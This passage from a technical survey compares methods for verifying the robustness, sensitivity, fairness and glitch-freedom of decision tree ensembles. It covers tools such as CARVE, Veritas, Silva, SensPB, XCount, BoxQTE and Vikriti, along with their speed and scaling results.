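| Malware | 0.005 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
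| Webspam | 0.0002 | 94% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the image datasets, the large-spread ensembles were far more robust at the larger ε and lost little or no accuracy. On the two security datasets, they lost 3 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. On the malware data, large-spread ensembles of 101 trees were only 88% to 89% accurate, about the same as an ordinary forest of 25 trees of depth 4 (88%). On webspam at the largest ε, the large-spread ensemble of 101 trees was worse than one of 25 shallower trees, which had an accuracy of 89% and a verified accuracy of 85%. Adding trees can evidently make an ensemble worse when the algorithm has to move many thresholds to fit them in.

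The ordinary malware models depended heavily on a few numerical features, while the restriction led the large-spread models to make more use of categorical and ordinal ones. The values of categorical and ordinal features are further apart, so a small perturbation rarely crosses a threshold, which may explain part of the gain in robustness.

Boosting recovered most of the lost accuracy. With 101 trees on webspam at ε = 0.0006, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reports an accuracy of 97% and a verified accuracy of 96%, compared with 85% and 82% for the majority-vote ensemble. However, the study left out the malware data, where the loss had been largest.

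The next table compares boosted models, each tuned for accuracy, at the largest perturbation tested under each norm. For ℓ0, ε is the number of features that may change. Silva verified the ordinary models under ℓ∞, and the mixed-integer program verified them under the other norms, with a limit of ten seconds per input. On webspam, the program timed out on more than 90% of inputs under ℓ0, and the paper gives no webspam figures for ordinary models under ℓ0 or ℓ1.

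| Dataset | Norm | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified accuracy, ordinary | Verified accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | L-infinity | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 68 ± 21% | 88% |
| Clothing | ℓ0 | 3 | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Clothing | ℓ1 | 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| Digits | L-infinity | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 85 ± 10% | 97% |
| Digits | ℓ0 | 3 | 99% | 99% | 44 ± 21% | 96% |
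| Digits | ℓ1 | 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 84 ± 4% | 84% |
| Webspam | L-infinity | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 79 ± 18% | 96% |
| Webspam | ℓ0 | 3 | 99% | 96% | – | 79% |
| Webspam | ℓ1 | 0.004 | 99% | 96% | – | 89% |

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the large-spread models lost no accuracy, but they were not clearly more robust. On clothing and webspam, their verified accuracy is near the top of the range for the ordinary models. The certain benefit is that verification gives an exact accuracy instead of a wide range. Under the ℓ1 norm, the large-spread clothing model was less robust than the ordinary one. The paper attributes such cases to the best large-spread model being much smaller than the best ordinary one. Since verification is fast, developers could instead choose among large-spread models by their verified accuracy, which is often impractical for ordinary models.

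### Speed, and where it comes from

CARVE verified the ensemble of 101 trees on all of the about 4,200 test images of the digits 2 and 6 at ε = 0.015 in 129 seconds, using 0.03 gigabytes of memory. Silva, run on the ordinary forest of the same size with a limit of 60 seconds per image, took 14,448 seconds, used all 64 gigabytes it was allowed and left some images undecided.

CARVE-GBM took 1 to 13 seconds to verify 500 inputs in every setting. On ordinary boosted models of the same size, the mixed-integer program took 23 to 902 seconds under ℓ0 and ℓ1. Silva took minutes under ℓ∞, except on the digit images. In a separate test on the clothing images, the speed-up grew from about 10 times to more than 400 times as the ensembles grew to 125 trees with up to 32 leaves each.

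These comparisons change both the model and the verifier. Neither study ran Silva on a large-spread ensemble. A verifier that begins with the tree-by-tree bound, as VoTE does, should certify every robust input of such an ensemble under the L-infinity norm without splitting any boxes. Much of the speed therefore probably comes from the model, and existing tools would benefit from it too.

The largest ensembles with a stated size had 101 trees of depth 6 or 125 trees with up to 32 leaves each, while Chen and colleagues verified ordinary models with up to 1,000 trees. The room for thresholds limits the size of a large-spread model. Verification time would hardly limit it, since that time grows in proportion to the number of nodes under the L-infinity norm.

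### Few features, few values and a fixed ε

If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.015, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 trees can use the feature. At ε = 0.1, at most five can, and at ε = 0.3, only two. This limit is manageable for a dataset with hundreds of features, such as pixels or word counts. With only eight features and an ε of 0.05, however, each feature can appear in at most ten trees, so if every tree tests four features, the ensemble can have no more than 20 trees.

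Features with few distinct values raise a separate problem for the boosted version. A yes/no feature offers only one useful split, and once a tree uses that split, the modified LightGBM blocks its threshold for all later trees. The majority-vote algorithm is more flexible because it can shift a threshold within the gap between two values without changing how the tree treats any training example.

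The main evidence on data with few features comes from two Twitter spam datasets, one with 15 features per account and the other with 25 per link. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* uses them to test three properties other than ordinary robustness, such as whether changing a single feature that spammers can cheaply manipulate never moves the score by more than a set amount. The large-spread models lost at most two percentage points of accuracy and satisfied all three properties on every test input. Verification took at most 12 seconds, even for the 63,401 test links. However, the best large-spread model for links initially recognised spam poorly, so the researchers had to give spam examples extra weight during training. The limits on score changes also came from earlier work, so these results do not show how often an adversary could change the prediction.

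Developers also have to choose ε before training. A model that is large-spread for one ε is large-spread for any smaller ε, but not necessarily for a larger one. If a prediction is robust at the chosen ε, CARVE can show that r* is larger than ε but not by how much. The tree-by-tree bound is still sound beyond ε but may not be exact. Under ℓ1, CARVE's calculation could become unsound beyond ε, because a single change might flip two trees and be counted twice when their distances are added.

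A larger ε requires wider gaps and can therefore lower accuracy. For the majority-vote ensembles of 101 trees on the clothing dataset, accuracy fell from 96% to 94% and then 92% as ε rose from 0.005 to 0.01 and 0.015. Andriushchenko and Hein trained their digit models for an ε of 0.3, twenty times the largest of these values. At that ε, hardly any two trees in a large-spread ensemble could share a pixel.

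## Certificates that go beyond one test point

A robustness certificate covers the perturbation region around one test input, but a deployed model receives other inputs. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Robustness* that a test set is only one sample, so a classifier could be robust on 70% of one test set and only 40% of another that represents the same distribution equally well.

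Verified accuracy on a random test set estimates how often the model will be correct and robust on new inputs. If 800 of 1,000 random inputs pass, the share among new inputs is about 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. But this estimate doesn't identify which new inputs are safe, and it fails if new inputs come from a different distribution. A guarantee for inputs outside the test set has to cover more of the input space.

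| Property | Inputs covered | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | One region around x | Every input in the region gets the same prediction as x |
| Resilience | All neighbours of x, and all attacks on them | No attack changes the prediction for any neighbour |
| Insensitivity to chosen features | The whole input space | No two inputs that differ only in those features get confidently opposite predictions |
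| Quantitative sensitivity | The whole input space | How many cells have a partner with a very different score? |
| Quantitative fairness | The whole input space | For what share of inputs does no permitted change alter the prediction? |
| Absence of glitches | The whole input space | The output never jumps and returns as one feature rises |

### Resilience

A prediction is resilient if it is correct and robust at the test input x, and if no attack can change the prediction for any neighbour of x. In the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, the neighbours are all inputs within a small L-infinity distance of x.

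If the attacks also form an L-infinity ball, resilience is the same as ordinary robustness with the two radii added. If the prediction is stable at every neighbour, it is constant across the neighbourhood and everything an attack can reach from it. In the three-tree example, r* for the input (0.5, 0.5) is 0.3, so at ε = 0.2 the prediction is resilient for neighbourhoods of radius up to 0.1. For L-infinity attacks, a single check with a larger region is enough to prove resilience, although Calzavara and colleagues write that traditional verifiers cannot readily prove it. If the attacker can change only one feature, checking one box per feature is enough.

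Their own method instead maps the stable parts of the input space without using any test data. It uses symbolic attacks, each consisting of a box of original inputs, a box of the positions an attack can move them to, and the attack's cost. In tree A, inputs with x1 ≤ 0.4 reach the +2 leaf without an attack. An attacker who can move x1 by 0.2 can also send inputs with x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 to that leaf, and inputs with x1 between 0.2 and 0.4 to the −2 leaf. Tree A's output is therefore unstable for x1 above 0.2 and up to 0.6.

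An ensemble's prediction can change only if some tree's output does, so the algorithm starts with the unstable areas of all the trees. For each symbolic attack, it bounds the ensemble's prediction on the boxes before and after the attack. It discards the attack if both boxes must get the same class, keeps the area as unstable if they must get different classes, and otherwise splits the boxes and tries again. The algorithm can safely stop early because it treats undecided areas as unstable.

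In the three-tree example at ε = 0.2, with both features between 0 and 1, the stable part is exactly the strip x2 ≤ 0.6. No attack on an input in the strip can raise x2 above 0.8, so the score stays negative. Every input above the strip has a counterexample.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on single trees and small forests, with an attacker who can change one feature. The neighbourhood radius was 0.05 for the breast-cancer data and 0.01 for the other datasets. The table gives a range for resilience, whose lower end comes from the stability map. The upper end comes from checking 100 random neighbours of each test input, since one fragile neighbour rules out resilience.

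| Model | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| cod-rna, one tree of depth 5 | 43.3% | 33.0–33.4% |
| cod-rna, 9 trees | 67.7% | 60.5–62.5% |
| diabetes, 9 trees | 65.6% | 61.7–62.3% |
| breast-cancer, one tree of depth 5, standard training | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| breast-cancer, one tree of depth 5, robust training | 94.1% | 79.3% |
| breast-cancer, 9 trees, standard training | 94.1% | 88.9–93.3% |
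| breast-cancer, 9 trees, robust training | 95.6% | 86.7–88.9% |

On the breast-cancer data, robust training gave the higher robustness but the lower resilience. The training algorithm probably leaves thresholds just beyond the largest change it trains against, so a slightly larger change crosses them. Certificates at a single ε would not show this weakness.

Another of their experiments provides weaker evidence. They replaced every test input with a random neighbour, repeated this 100 times, and measured robustness on each new test set. On the diabetes data, robustness ranged from 63.0% to 70.1% for a standard forest. But that test set has only about 154 inputs, so sampling error alone is almost 4 percentage points in either direction.

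Mapping the whole input space takes a lot of computation. With 20 threads, the analysis took seconds for 9 trees and about 16 minutes for 17, whereas local verifiers handle hundreds of trees. But once computed, the map works for any later test set. A developer can also use it to build a classifier that abstains outside the stable area, so that every prediction it does make is certified.

### Sensitivity: do two such inputs exist anywhere?

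A local certificate can miss a feature's influence elsewhere in the input space. In the three-tree example, if x1 stays at 0.5, no value of x2 makes the score positive. But at x1 = 0.3, raising x2 from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the score from −2 to +1.

Ahmad and colleagues define sensitivity for a chosen set of features F and a confidence margin p. An ensemble is sensitive to F if two inputs x and x′ exist that agree on all other features and satisfy

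$$\sigma(f(x)) \ge 0.5 + p \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(f(x')) \le 0.5 - p,$$

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score into the probability of the positive class. The features in F may change by any amount. With p = 0.15, one score must be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62, so the three-tree ensemble is sensitive to x2. It is also sensitive to x1, since at x2 = 0.9 the score can be −3 or +1. With p = 0.25, one score would have to reach 1.10. No input scores that high, so the ensemble is not sensitive to any feature at that margin.

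If F contains a protected attribute such as sex, a proof of insensitivity shows that changing this attribute alone never turns any applicant's confident yes into a confident no. The proof doesn't rule out discrimination through correlated features, because it holds those features fixed.

The problem is NP-complete even when F contains a single feature. Like Kantchelian and colleagues, Ahmad and colleagues turn each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a small tree, here of depth 3, so that the score is positive only if all clauses hold. They then add a clause with just one new variable. Changing this variable can flip the prediction only if some assignment satisfies the original formula.

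*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* extends the hardness result to stumps, for which local L-infinity verification is easy. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly k. Each number u becomes a stump that outputs 0 or u, and one more stump outputs −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Changing the last stump's feature flips the sign of the ensemble's total output only if the chosen numbers add up to k. Sensitivity verification is harder than local verification because the verifier must also search for a starting input at which the change matters, instead of being given one. If the number of features outside F has a fixed limit, the stump problem can be solved in polynomial time.

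SensPB, a tool by Ahmad and colleagues, encodes two copies of the ensemble as pseudo-Boolean constraints. Each copy has a 0/1 variable for every threshold and every node, and the threshold variables for features outside F must match between the copies. SensPB rounds the leaf values to a grid in the direction that makes a sensitive pair easier to find, so a negative answer proves that no such pair exists. A reported pair may fall slightly short of the required confidence, by about 0.1 in each score at the precision they used, but running the model on the pair reveals this.

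They tested one feature at a time with p = 0.15 and a limit of one hour. The last column gives the share of tested features to which the model was sensitive.

| Model | Trees × depth | SensPB, average | SMT, average | Sensitive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 × 6 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s | 36% |
| cod-rna | 80 × 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 100% |
| Two digits | 50 × 6 | 14.9 s | over an hour | 0% |
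| ijcnn1 | 60 × 8 | 331 s | over an hour | 100% |
| HIGGS | 100 × 8 | 1,188 s | over an hour | 100% |

For the last two models, checks on some features hit the time limit, and the percentages presumably exclude those features. For the digits and HIGGS, the researchers tested only ten features. A stricter margin can also take much longer to check. On the ijcnn1 model, raising p from 0.15 to 0.4 increased the time from 16 to 1,100 seconds.

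Veritas, which can search for two inputs at once, found no solution within an hour for the digits or HIGGS and ran out of memory on ijcnn1. However, it had to find the largest possible difference between two scores, while SensPB could stop at any pair beyond the margin.

The pairs may be unrealistic. On handwritten digits, a solver can return two meaningless blobs that the model classifies as a 3 and an 8. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* offers two remedies. One maximises the product of the feature values' frequencies in the data. The other finds boxes that contain no data points and excludes them from the search. Together they reduced the average distance between the data and the nearest counterexample region from 0.57 to 0.17. However, if the solver finds no pair after excluding boxes, that result covers only the rest of the input space.

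The paper's tool, SViM, also speeds up the mixed-integer program. If the path to a leaf tests no feature in F, the two inputs either both reach that leaf or both miss it. Such leaves cancel out of the difference between the scores, making the constraint much shorter. SViM finished all 1,290 two-class problems within an hour each, while SensPB timed out on 205. The abstract mentions 800 trees of depth 8, but the only 800-tree ensembles in the benchmark list have average depths of 4 and 5.

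### How much of the input space?

Several of these models were sensitive to every feature tested, so a yes/no answer cannot show which of them is worse. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (published in May 2026) counts how often sensitivity occurs. The ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into cells with a constant score. A cell counts as sensitive if another cell exists that

- has the same intervals for all features outside F,
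- lies at most d thresholds away in the features in F, and
- has a score that differs by more than a chosen gap G.

The three-tree example has nine cells. Let F be x2, d = 2 and G = 2. Moving from the first column of the score table to the last raises the score by 3, while moving one column raises it by only 1.5. The six cells in the outer columns are therefore sensitive. Two of them score −6 and −3, so the count includes changes that leave the prediction the same.

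The paper's tool, XCount, takes each pair of settings, at most d thresholds apart, for the features in F. It removes the branches they rule out and subtracts one version of each tree from the other. It then adds up the differences using an algebraic decision diagram (a binary decision diagram with numbers at its leaves) and finds the cells where the total exceeds G.

The same cell can appear for several pairs, so adding the counts would overestimate the total. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the sensitive cells and deletes repeats. When the sample becomes too large, XCount halves the sampling rate and discards about half of the sample. The estimate is the final sample size divided by the final sampling rate. In the experiments, XCount guaranteed an error of at most 10% with at least 90% confidence.

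With limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, compared with 721 for Ganak, a general tool for exact counting. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems whose ensembles had more than about 400 thresholds. Counting therefore scales much less well than searching for a single pair.

The count is useful for comparing models. On census data, stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages extra splits) reduced the number of sensitive cells while barely affecting accuracy. To make the counts comparable, the researchers divided the input space at the thresholds of all the models together. A count from one model is harder to interpret because every cell counts equally, regardless of its size or how many real records, if any, fall into it.

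Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measure the proportion of inputs instead of the number of cells. Their fairness measure is the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same no matter what values the sensitive attributes take and how each other attribute changes within a set tolerance. A related robustness measure treats all attributes alike.

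Both measures consider only inputs that the classifier predicts with confidence above a threshold κ. Without this condition, almost any useful classifier would fail a test over the whole input space, because nearby inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different predictions.

In the three-tree example, with a tolerance of 0.2 and no confidence condition, the robustness measure is 60%, the area of the stable strip x2 ≤ 0.6. If κ is 0.75, only inputs with a score above 1.10 or below −1.10 count. They cover 68% of the unit square, including the whole strip, so the measure rises to 60/68, or 88%. The model is the same in both cases, so a fairness percentage means little unless κ is reported with it.

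The method, BoxQTE, relies on the fact that the boxes of the feasible leaf combinations cover the input space without overlapping. For two boxes with different predictions, it can compute exactly which inputs in the first have a counterexample in the second. In the example, enlarging the box x1 ≤ 0.4, x2 > 0.8 by the tolerance gives x1 ≤ 0.6, x2 > 0.6. The enlarged box contains the whole cell with score −4.5, so every input in that cell has a counterexample.

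Checking every pair of boxes would take too long, so Zhao and colleagues use an SMT solver to find the pairs that contain counterexamples. BoxQTE can be stopped at any time and returns both a lower and an upper bound, while the refinement method they adapted from neural networks gives only a lower bound. They report that BoxQTE was also faster on five datasets.

This adds to a local certificate by measuring how much of the input space satisfies the property and locating the failures. But the percentage is a share of the input space, not of the population. If most applicants fall in the 12% of the space where predictions can change, a model that scores 88% may still treat most of them unfairly.

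### Glitches: the output jumps and returns

Sensitivity includes expected changes, such as a higher income turning a loan rejection into an approval. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks for a more suspicious pattern, in which the output changes and then changes back as one feature rises. For example, a model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65.

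A glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in feature i, with x in the middle. The output at x must be either lower than at both ends or higher than at both ends, and

$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\;|f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{x_i^+ - x_i^-} \ge \alpha.$$

The magnitude of a glitch is the largest α for which this holds. It is large when the output changes a lot over a short distance. In the three-tree example with x2 = 0.9, the score is +1 at x1 = 0.4, −3 at 0.5 and +1 just above 0.6. The smaller of the two jumps is 4 and the distance between the outer points is about 0.2, so the magnitude is almost 20.

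This glitch comes from the nearby thresholds of trees A and B. A single tree that tests the same feature twice can also produce a glitch, although Chandra and colleagues state that every glitch involves thresholds in two different trees. Large-spread training would therefore prevent narrow glitches between trees, but not within a tree.

Deciding whether a glitch of a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The search tool, Vikriti, uses a mixed-integer program with three copies of the ensemble, one for each input. It requires the predicted class to change and change back, which the general definition does not. A negative answer therefore does not rule out glitches in the score that never cross the decision boundary.

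Chandra and colleagues searched 15 models, including ten that Chen and colleagues had published, and found at least one glitch in each. For α = 0.001, the table gives the number of features with a glitch, without one, and still undecided after 5,000 seconds.

| Dataset | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 3 / 5 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| diabetes | 8 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 2 / 0 |
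| ijcnn1 | 12 / 10 / 0 | 12 / 10 / 0 |
| webspam | 98 / 1 / 0 | 68 / 7 / 1 |
| Two digits | 249 / 106 / 2 | 254 / 100 / 21 |

Robust training did not remove glitches, but an α of 0.001 is a very low threshold. The features run from 0 to 1, so an output that moves by 0.001 and back over a feature's entire range counts as a glitch if it crosses the decision boundary. The largest magnitude on the ijcnn1 models was 0.12, which by the definition means a change of only 0.012 over a tenth of the range. Unless Vikriti scales the output differently, many of these glitches are mild fluctuations near a decision boundary.

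One case does look like a real fault. With the other features fixed, a breast-cancer model's predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as the "mean concave points" of the cells increased. More concave points usually indicate a higher risk, and three oncologists independently confirmed that the drop was an anomaly.

Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches are better evidence of a fault than ordinary robustness violations. They found 258 robustness violations and 34 glitches in the neighborhoods of 2,200 test inputs for one ijcnn1 model. In 35 of the violations, nearby training examples already had different labels, so a change in prediction was expected. They don't report the same count for glitches, so the experiment shows that glitches are rarer but not that a larger share of them are faults.

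The running time depends on the question. For the two ijcnn1 models, checking one feature took 4 to 29 seconds on average, and finding the largest glitch in any feature took three to seven minutes. On the digit models, the search for the largest glitch timed out. An SMT version of the check did not finish for a single feature of the ijcnn1, webspam or digit models.

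## Speed, tightness and scale compared

The verifiers for ordinary robustness share three steps. They discard the leaves that the perturbation region cannot reach, intersect the boxes of the remaining leaves to find incompatible ones, and bound what the trees not yet examined could add to the score. VoTE, Silva, Veritas and the multi-level method carry out all three themselves. VeriGB prunes the trees and passes the rest to Z3. In the exact mixed-integer program, the constraints exclude incompatible leaves and the continuous relaxation supplies the bound. In the three-tree example at ε = 0.2, each method has to exclude the same pair of leaves, A's +2 and B's +1, before it can certify the prediction.

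The tools differ most in how they order the search, which determines what the user has if time runs out.

| Tool | Answer | What a timeout leaves | Counterexamples | Regions and conditions | Largest ensemble reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | Exact | Bounds on r*, usually far apart | Yes, the closest one | L-infinity, ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2; linear conditions | 1,000 trees, two classes |
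| VeriGB | Exact | No verdict | Yes | L-infinity, total change; linear conditions | 500 trees (house prices); probably 1,000 over ten classes (digits) |
| VoTE | Exact | No verdict | Yes | Boxes; user-written property checkers | 150 boosted trees of depth 10 |
| Silva | Exact for boxes | No verdict | Yes, a whole box of them | Boxes | 150 boosted trees of depth 10 |
| Multi-level method | Bound; exact once all trees are merged | Bound from the last finished level | Only after merging all trees | Boxes; every ℓp norm in the extended version | 1,000 trees, two classes |
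| Veritas | Bound that tightens until exact | Bound, and usually an input with its score | Often before the search ends | Boxes; conditions such as "exactly one of these features"; pairs of inputs | 1,000 trees, two classes |
| CARVE and CARVE-GBM | Exact for large-spread ensembles | Little risk of a timeout under L-infinity | Can be assembled from attacks on single trees | Every ℓp norm, up to the ε set in training | 101 trees of depth 6; 125 trees with up to 32 leaves |

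Only the last row has a useful upper bound on running time. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* points out that Silva has no such bound and relies on typical problems being easier than the worst case. The same is true of the other tools for arbitrary ensembles.

Speed comparisons between approximate methods are hard to interpret unless the bounds are equally tight. Devos and colleagues therefore measured how long Veritas took to match the best bound that merging found. In 12,600 bound calculations on handwritten digits, Veritas was faster in 98% of cases, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. On randomly chosen boxes, it was faster in 90% of cases on HIGGS and 98% overall. This measure may overstate Veritas's advantage, because merging's best bound comes from its last and slowest level, which may tighten the bound only slightly compared with the previous level.

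### What makes an input hard to verify

Suppose the perturbation region touches n₁ leaves of the first tree, n₂ of the second, and so on. Before the verifier excludes any conflicts, the number of leaf combinations is

$$n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_K.$$

The number of trees is a poor guide to the size of the search without the number of reachable leaves per tree. The leaf counts multiply, so a tree with one reachable leaf adds nothing to the search. An ensemble of 1,000 trees in which 980 have one reachable leaf and 20 have two has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. An ensemble of 100 trees with four reachable leaves each has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

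Deeper trees usually have more reachable leaves. Each extra level can double the number of leaves in a tree, as Sato and colleagues note, so the boxes get narrower and the same region touches more of them. Longer paths also test more features, which creates more conflicts between trees, but usually not enough to offset the growth.

The number of features matters mainly because it affects how often these conflicts occur. VoTE's collision and digit tests showed that conflicts are common when the trees must split on the same few features and rare when hundreds are available.

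A larger ε brings more thresholds within reach. In the three-tree example, the counts are:

| ε | Combinations of reachable leaves | Feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 9 |

The prediction's margin, or the score's distance from zero, doesn't change these counts, but it affects how many combinations the verifier has to examine. If both leaves of tree A were 5 points lower, the region at ε = 0.2 would still contain six feasible combinations, but the tree-by-tree bound would fall from +3.5 to −1.5 and rule out a counterexample immediately. If both leaves were 1 point higher, the first combination that VoTE completes would score +0.5 and be a counterexample. The hard inputs lie between these two cases, where no counterexample exists but a loose bound cannot rule one out.

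Tests by Silva's developers show that verification time can vary widely between inputs on a single model. For a digit forest with 50 trees of depth 10, verification took 0.44 seconds per image on average, but the slowest tenth of the images averaged 4.4 seconds and the slowest image took 42 seconds. For a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 10, the average was 0.01 seconds and the maximum was 33 seconds, so one image accounted for more than a fifth of the total time for all 10,000.

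### How fast verification time grows

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) measured the effect of model size. They ran the exact program on one processor core with SCIP, an open-source solver. Their six datasets ranged from 178 wine samples to extracts of up to 10,000 records from census, malware and payment-fraud data.

In the first experiment, Gerlach and colleagues trained random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. For each forest, they searched for the ε at which an adversary could change about a tenth of the correct predictions. Verification time rose steeply with both depth and the number of trees. They conclude that the growth is exponential but add that it could be a large polynomial, and five values of each setting are hardly enough to distinguish the two. Using a tenth of the trees made verification 10 to more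 than 1,000 times faster. The growth therefore varied widely, since a factor of 10 would mean that time grew only in proportion to the number of trees.

Depth probably has a larger effect at a fixed ε than in these measurements. On the larger or more complex datasets, the ε that met the 10% target tended to shrink as the trees got deeper, so the solver had smaller regions to check.

The second experiment compared eight ways of training an ensemble, each with its own tuned settings. Verifying a test set of at most about 2,000 inputs took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. Most of this variation came from the dataset, but on each dataset the slowest ensemble to verify still took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

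Groot and Robust RF, which account for an adversary when choosing a forest's splits, trained in at most about four seconds but took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Robust Boost, the method of Andriushchenko and Hein, was about ten times faster to verify than to train. Verification time matters when tuning a model for robustness, because each candidate must be verified. Gerlach and colleagues suggest using an approximate verifier such as the multi-level method during tuning, or checking fewer inputs. In their preliminary tests, a heuristic attack gave inconsistent results.

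### Forests against boosted trees

Boosted models were faster to verify than forests in this study. Ordinary forests, Groot and Robust RF all took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. Robust Boost was the slowest boosted method but was often still faster than most forests, by a factor of up to ten. The paper describes Robust Boost as boosting decision stumps. If the tuned models were stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein's sorting method could have verified them exactly without a solver.

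Silva's developers found the opposite on Sensorless, a dataset with 48 measurements of electric drive signals and 11 classes. They let each feature change by 0.01 of its range and verified 10,000 test inputs.

| Trees × depth | Forest: accuracy | Forest: time | Boosted: accuracy | Boosted: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 5 | 89.8% | 2.9 s | 97.7% | 36 s |
| 25 × 5 | 89.5% | 6.2 s | 98.1% | 142 s |
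| 25 × 6 | – | – | 98.8% | 836 s |
| 20 × 10 | 99.6% | 20 s | – | – |

The boosted models took 12 to 23 times as long to verify as forests with the same number and depth of trees. The boosted models were also much more accurate, so equal size may not be the fairest comparison. But the forest with 20 trees of depth 10 was more accurate and faster to verify than every boosted model in the table.

Gerlach and colleagues tuned the number and depth of trees separately for each method, so model size could explain part of their result. They doubt that it explains all of it and suspect that how the trees are built also affects how hard the problem is for the solver, but they leave the question open.

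Tree shape does not consistently make one kind of model faster to verify. Silva verified CatBoost models much faster than forests on the MNIST digits. If its developers also used CatBoost on Sensorless, models with the same tree shape were much slower to verify than forests on that dataset.

The distance between inputs and thresholds may explain the difference. A CatBoost tree uses the same test at every node on a level, so every path includes every test. Each test that the adversary can flip doubles the number of reachable leaves, provided the tests use different features. Changing pixels by one grey level flips few tests on a digit image, where most pixels are completely black or white. A change of 1% in 48 continuous measurements could flip many more.

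The number of classes is another possible explanation. Five of the six datasets used by Gerlach and colleagues have two classes, and the sixth has three. Sensorless has 11, so 25 trees per class would mean 275 trees in a model that uses a separate set for each class, as XGBoost does, while a forest needs only one set for all classes.

The 2024 multi-class experiments by Devos and colleagues support this explanation. On Sensorless, they compared an XGBoost model with five trees per class, 55 in total, with a forest of ten trees. When Veritas searched over all classes together, it took 0.36 seconds on average for the boosted model and less than 0.01 for the forest. When it compared two classes at a time, each comparison involved only ten boosted trees, and all the comparisons together took less than 0.01 seconds for the boosted model and 0.05 for the forest. The forest's trees were one level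 deeper, which may partly explain why it took longer in the second case.

But Silva verified boosted models much faster than forests on MNIST, which has ten classes, almost as many as Sensorless. The number of classes therefore cannot explain both results unless Silva's developers used different libraries for the two datasets. They may have, because they modelled the Sensorless experiment on earlier work with XGBoost.

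A difference in robustness doesn't explain the reversal either. On Sensorless, 15% of the boosted model's predictions were stable with 25 trees of depth 5, compared with 31% of the forest's. The boosted model had more counterexamples, which should have let Silva stop earlier.

VoTE's times on digits also depended on the particular models. In the 2019 tests by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10 took 23,292 seconds, about three times as long as a forest of the same size. In the 2020 comparison by Silva's developers, VoTE took 5 seconds for a boosted model of that size and 7,704 for the forest. The evidence does not support a general rule that one kind of ensemble is easier to verify.

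### Does verification scale to thousands of trees?

The largest ensembles in these robustness experiments have about 1,000 trees, so the results don't show that verification works for several thousand trees. The best evidence at that size comes from a single task, telling the digits 2 and 6 apart. In the 2021 tests by Devos and colleagues, the exact program took an average of 0.66 seconds per image on the model for this task, while merging and Veritas proved lower bounds that were, on average, 92% and 95% of the average r*. VeriGB's largest ten-digit model probably also had 1,000 trees in total, but Z3 timed out on 60% of the images.

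Exact results for hundreds of trees vary just as much. The exact program took 44 minutes per input on the 300-tree HIGGS model, about 4,000 times as long as on the 1,000-tree digit model. VeriGB settled 84% of the checks on 500-tree house-price models. SViM answered sensitivity questions within an hour each for ensembles of up to 800 trees, but those trees had average depths of only 4 and 5. Published exact results for Silva and VoTE cover up to 150 trees. Veritas computed bounds on randomly chosen boxes for ensembles of up to 500 trees, but the bounds got looser as the ensembles had more and deeper trees.

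The digit model may be easy to verify because most of its trees keep only one reachable leaf. Other 1,000-tree models may not be as easy.

Many tools from 2025 and 2026 check properties other than ordinary robustness, often on smaller models. XCount, from *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, handled at most 100 trees of depth 6. SensPB's hardest reported model had 100 trees of depth 8.

### CERBO: a different kind of certificate

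CERBO certifies that a person rejected by a model has recourse, meaning that they can reverse the decision with a limited change. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported that its certifier took a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person on XGBoost and LightGBM models. The models had up to 1,000 trees, though some were probably smaller because training could stop early.

A robustness certificate proves that no permitted change reverses the prediction. A recourse certificate proves that at least one does, so for the same person and the same set of changes, it shows that the rejection is not robust. CERBO's speed is evidence about finding guaranteed counterexamples, which is often much easier than proving that none exist.

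The certifier goes through the trees once. In each tree, it selects the branch with the highest minimum leaf value, counting only branches and leaves the person can reach. It adds that minimum to a running total and restricts the box to the selected branch for all later trees. If the final total is positive, the model approves every reachable input in the remaining box, including the one closest to the person's current values.

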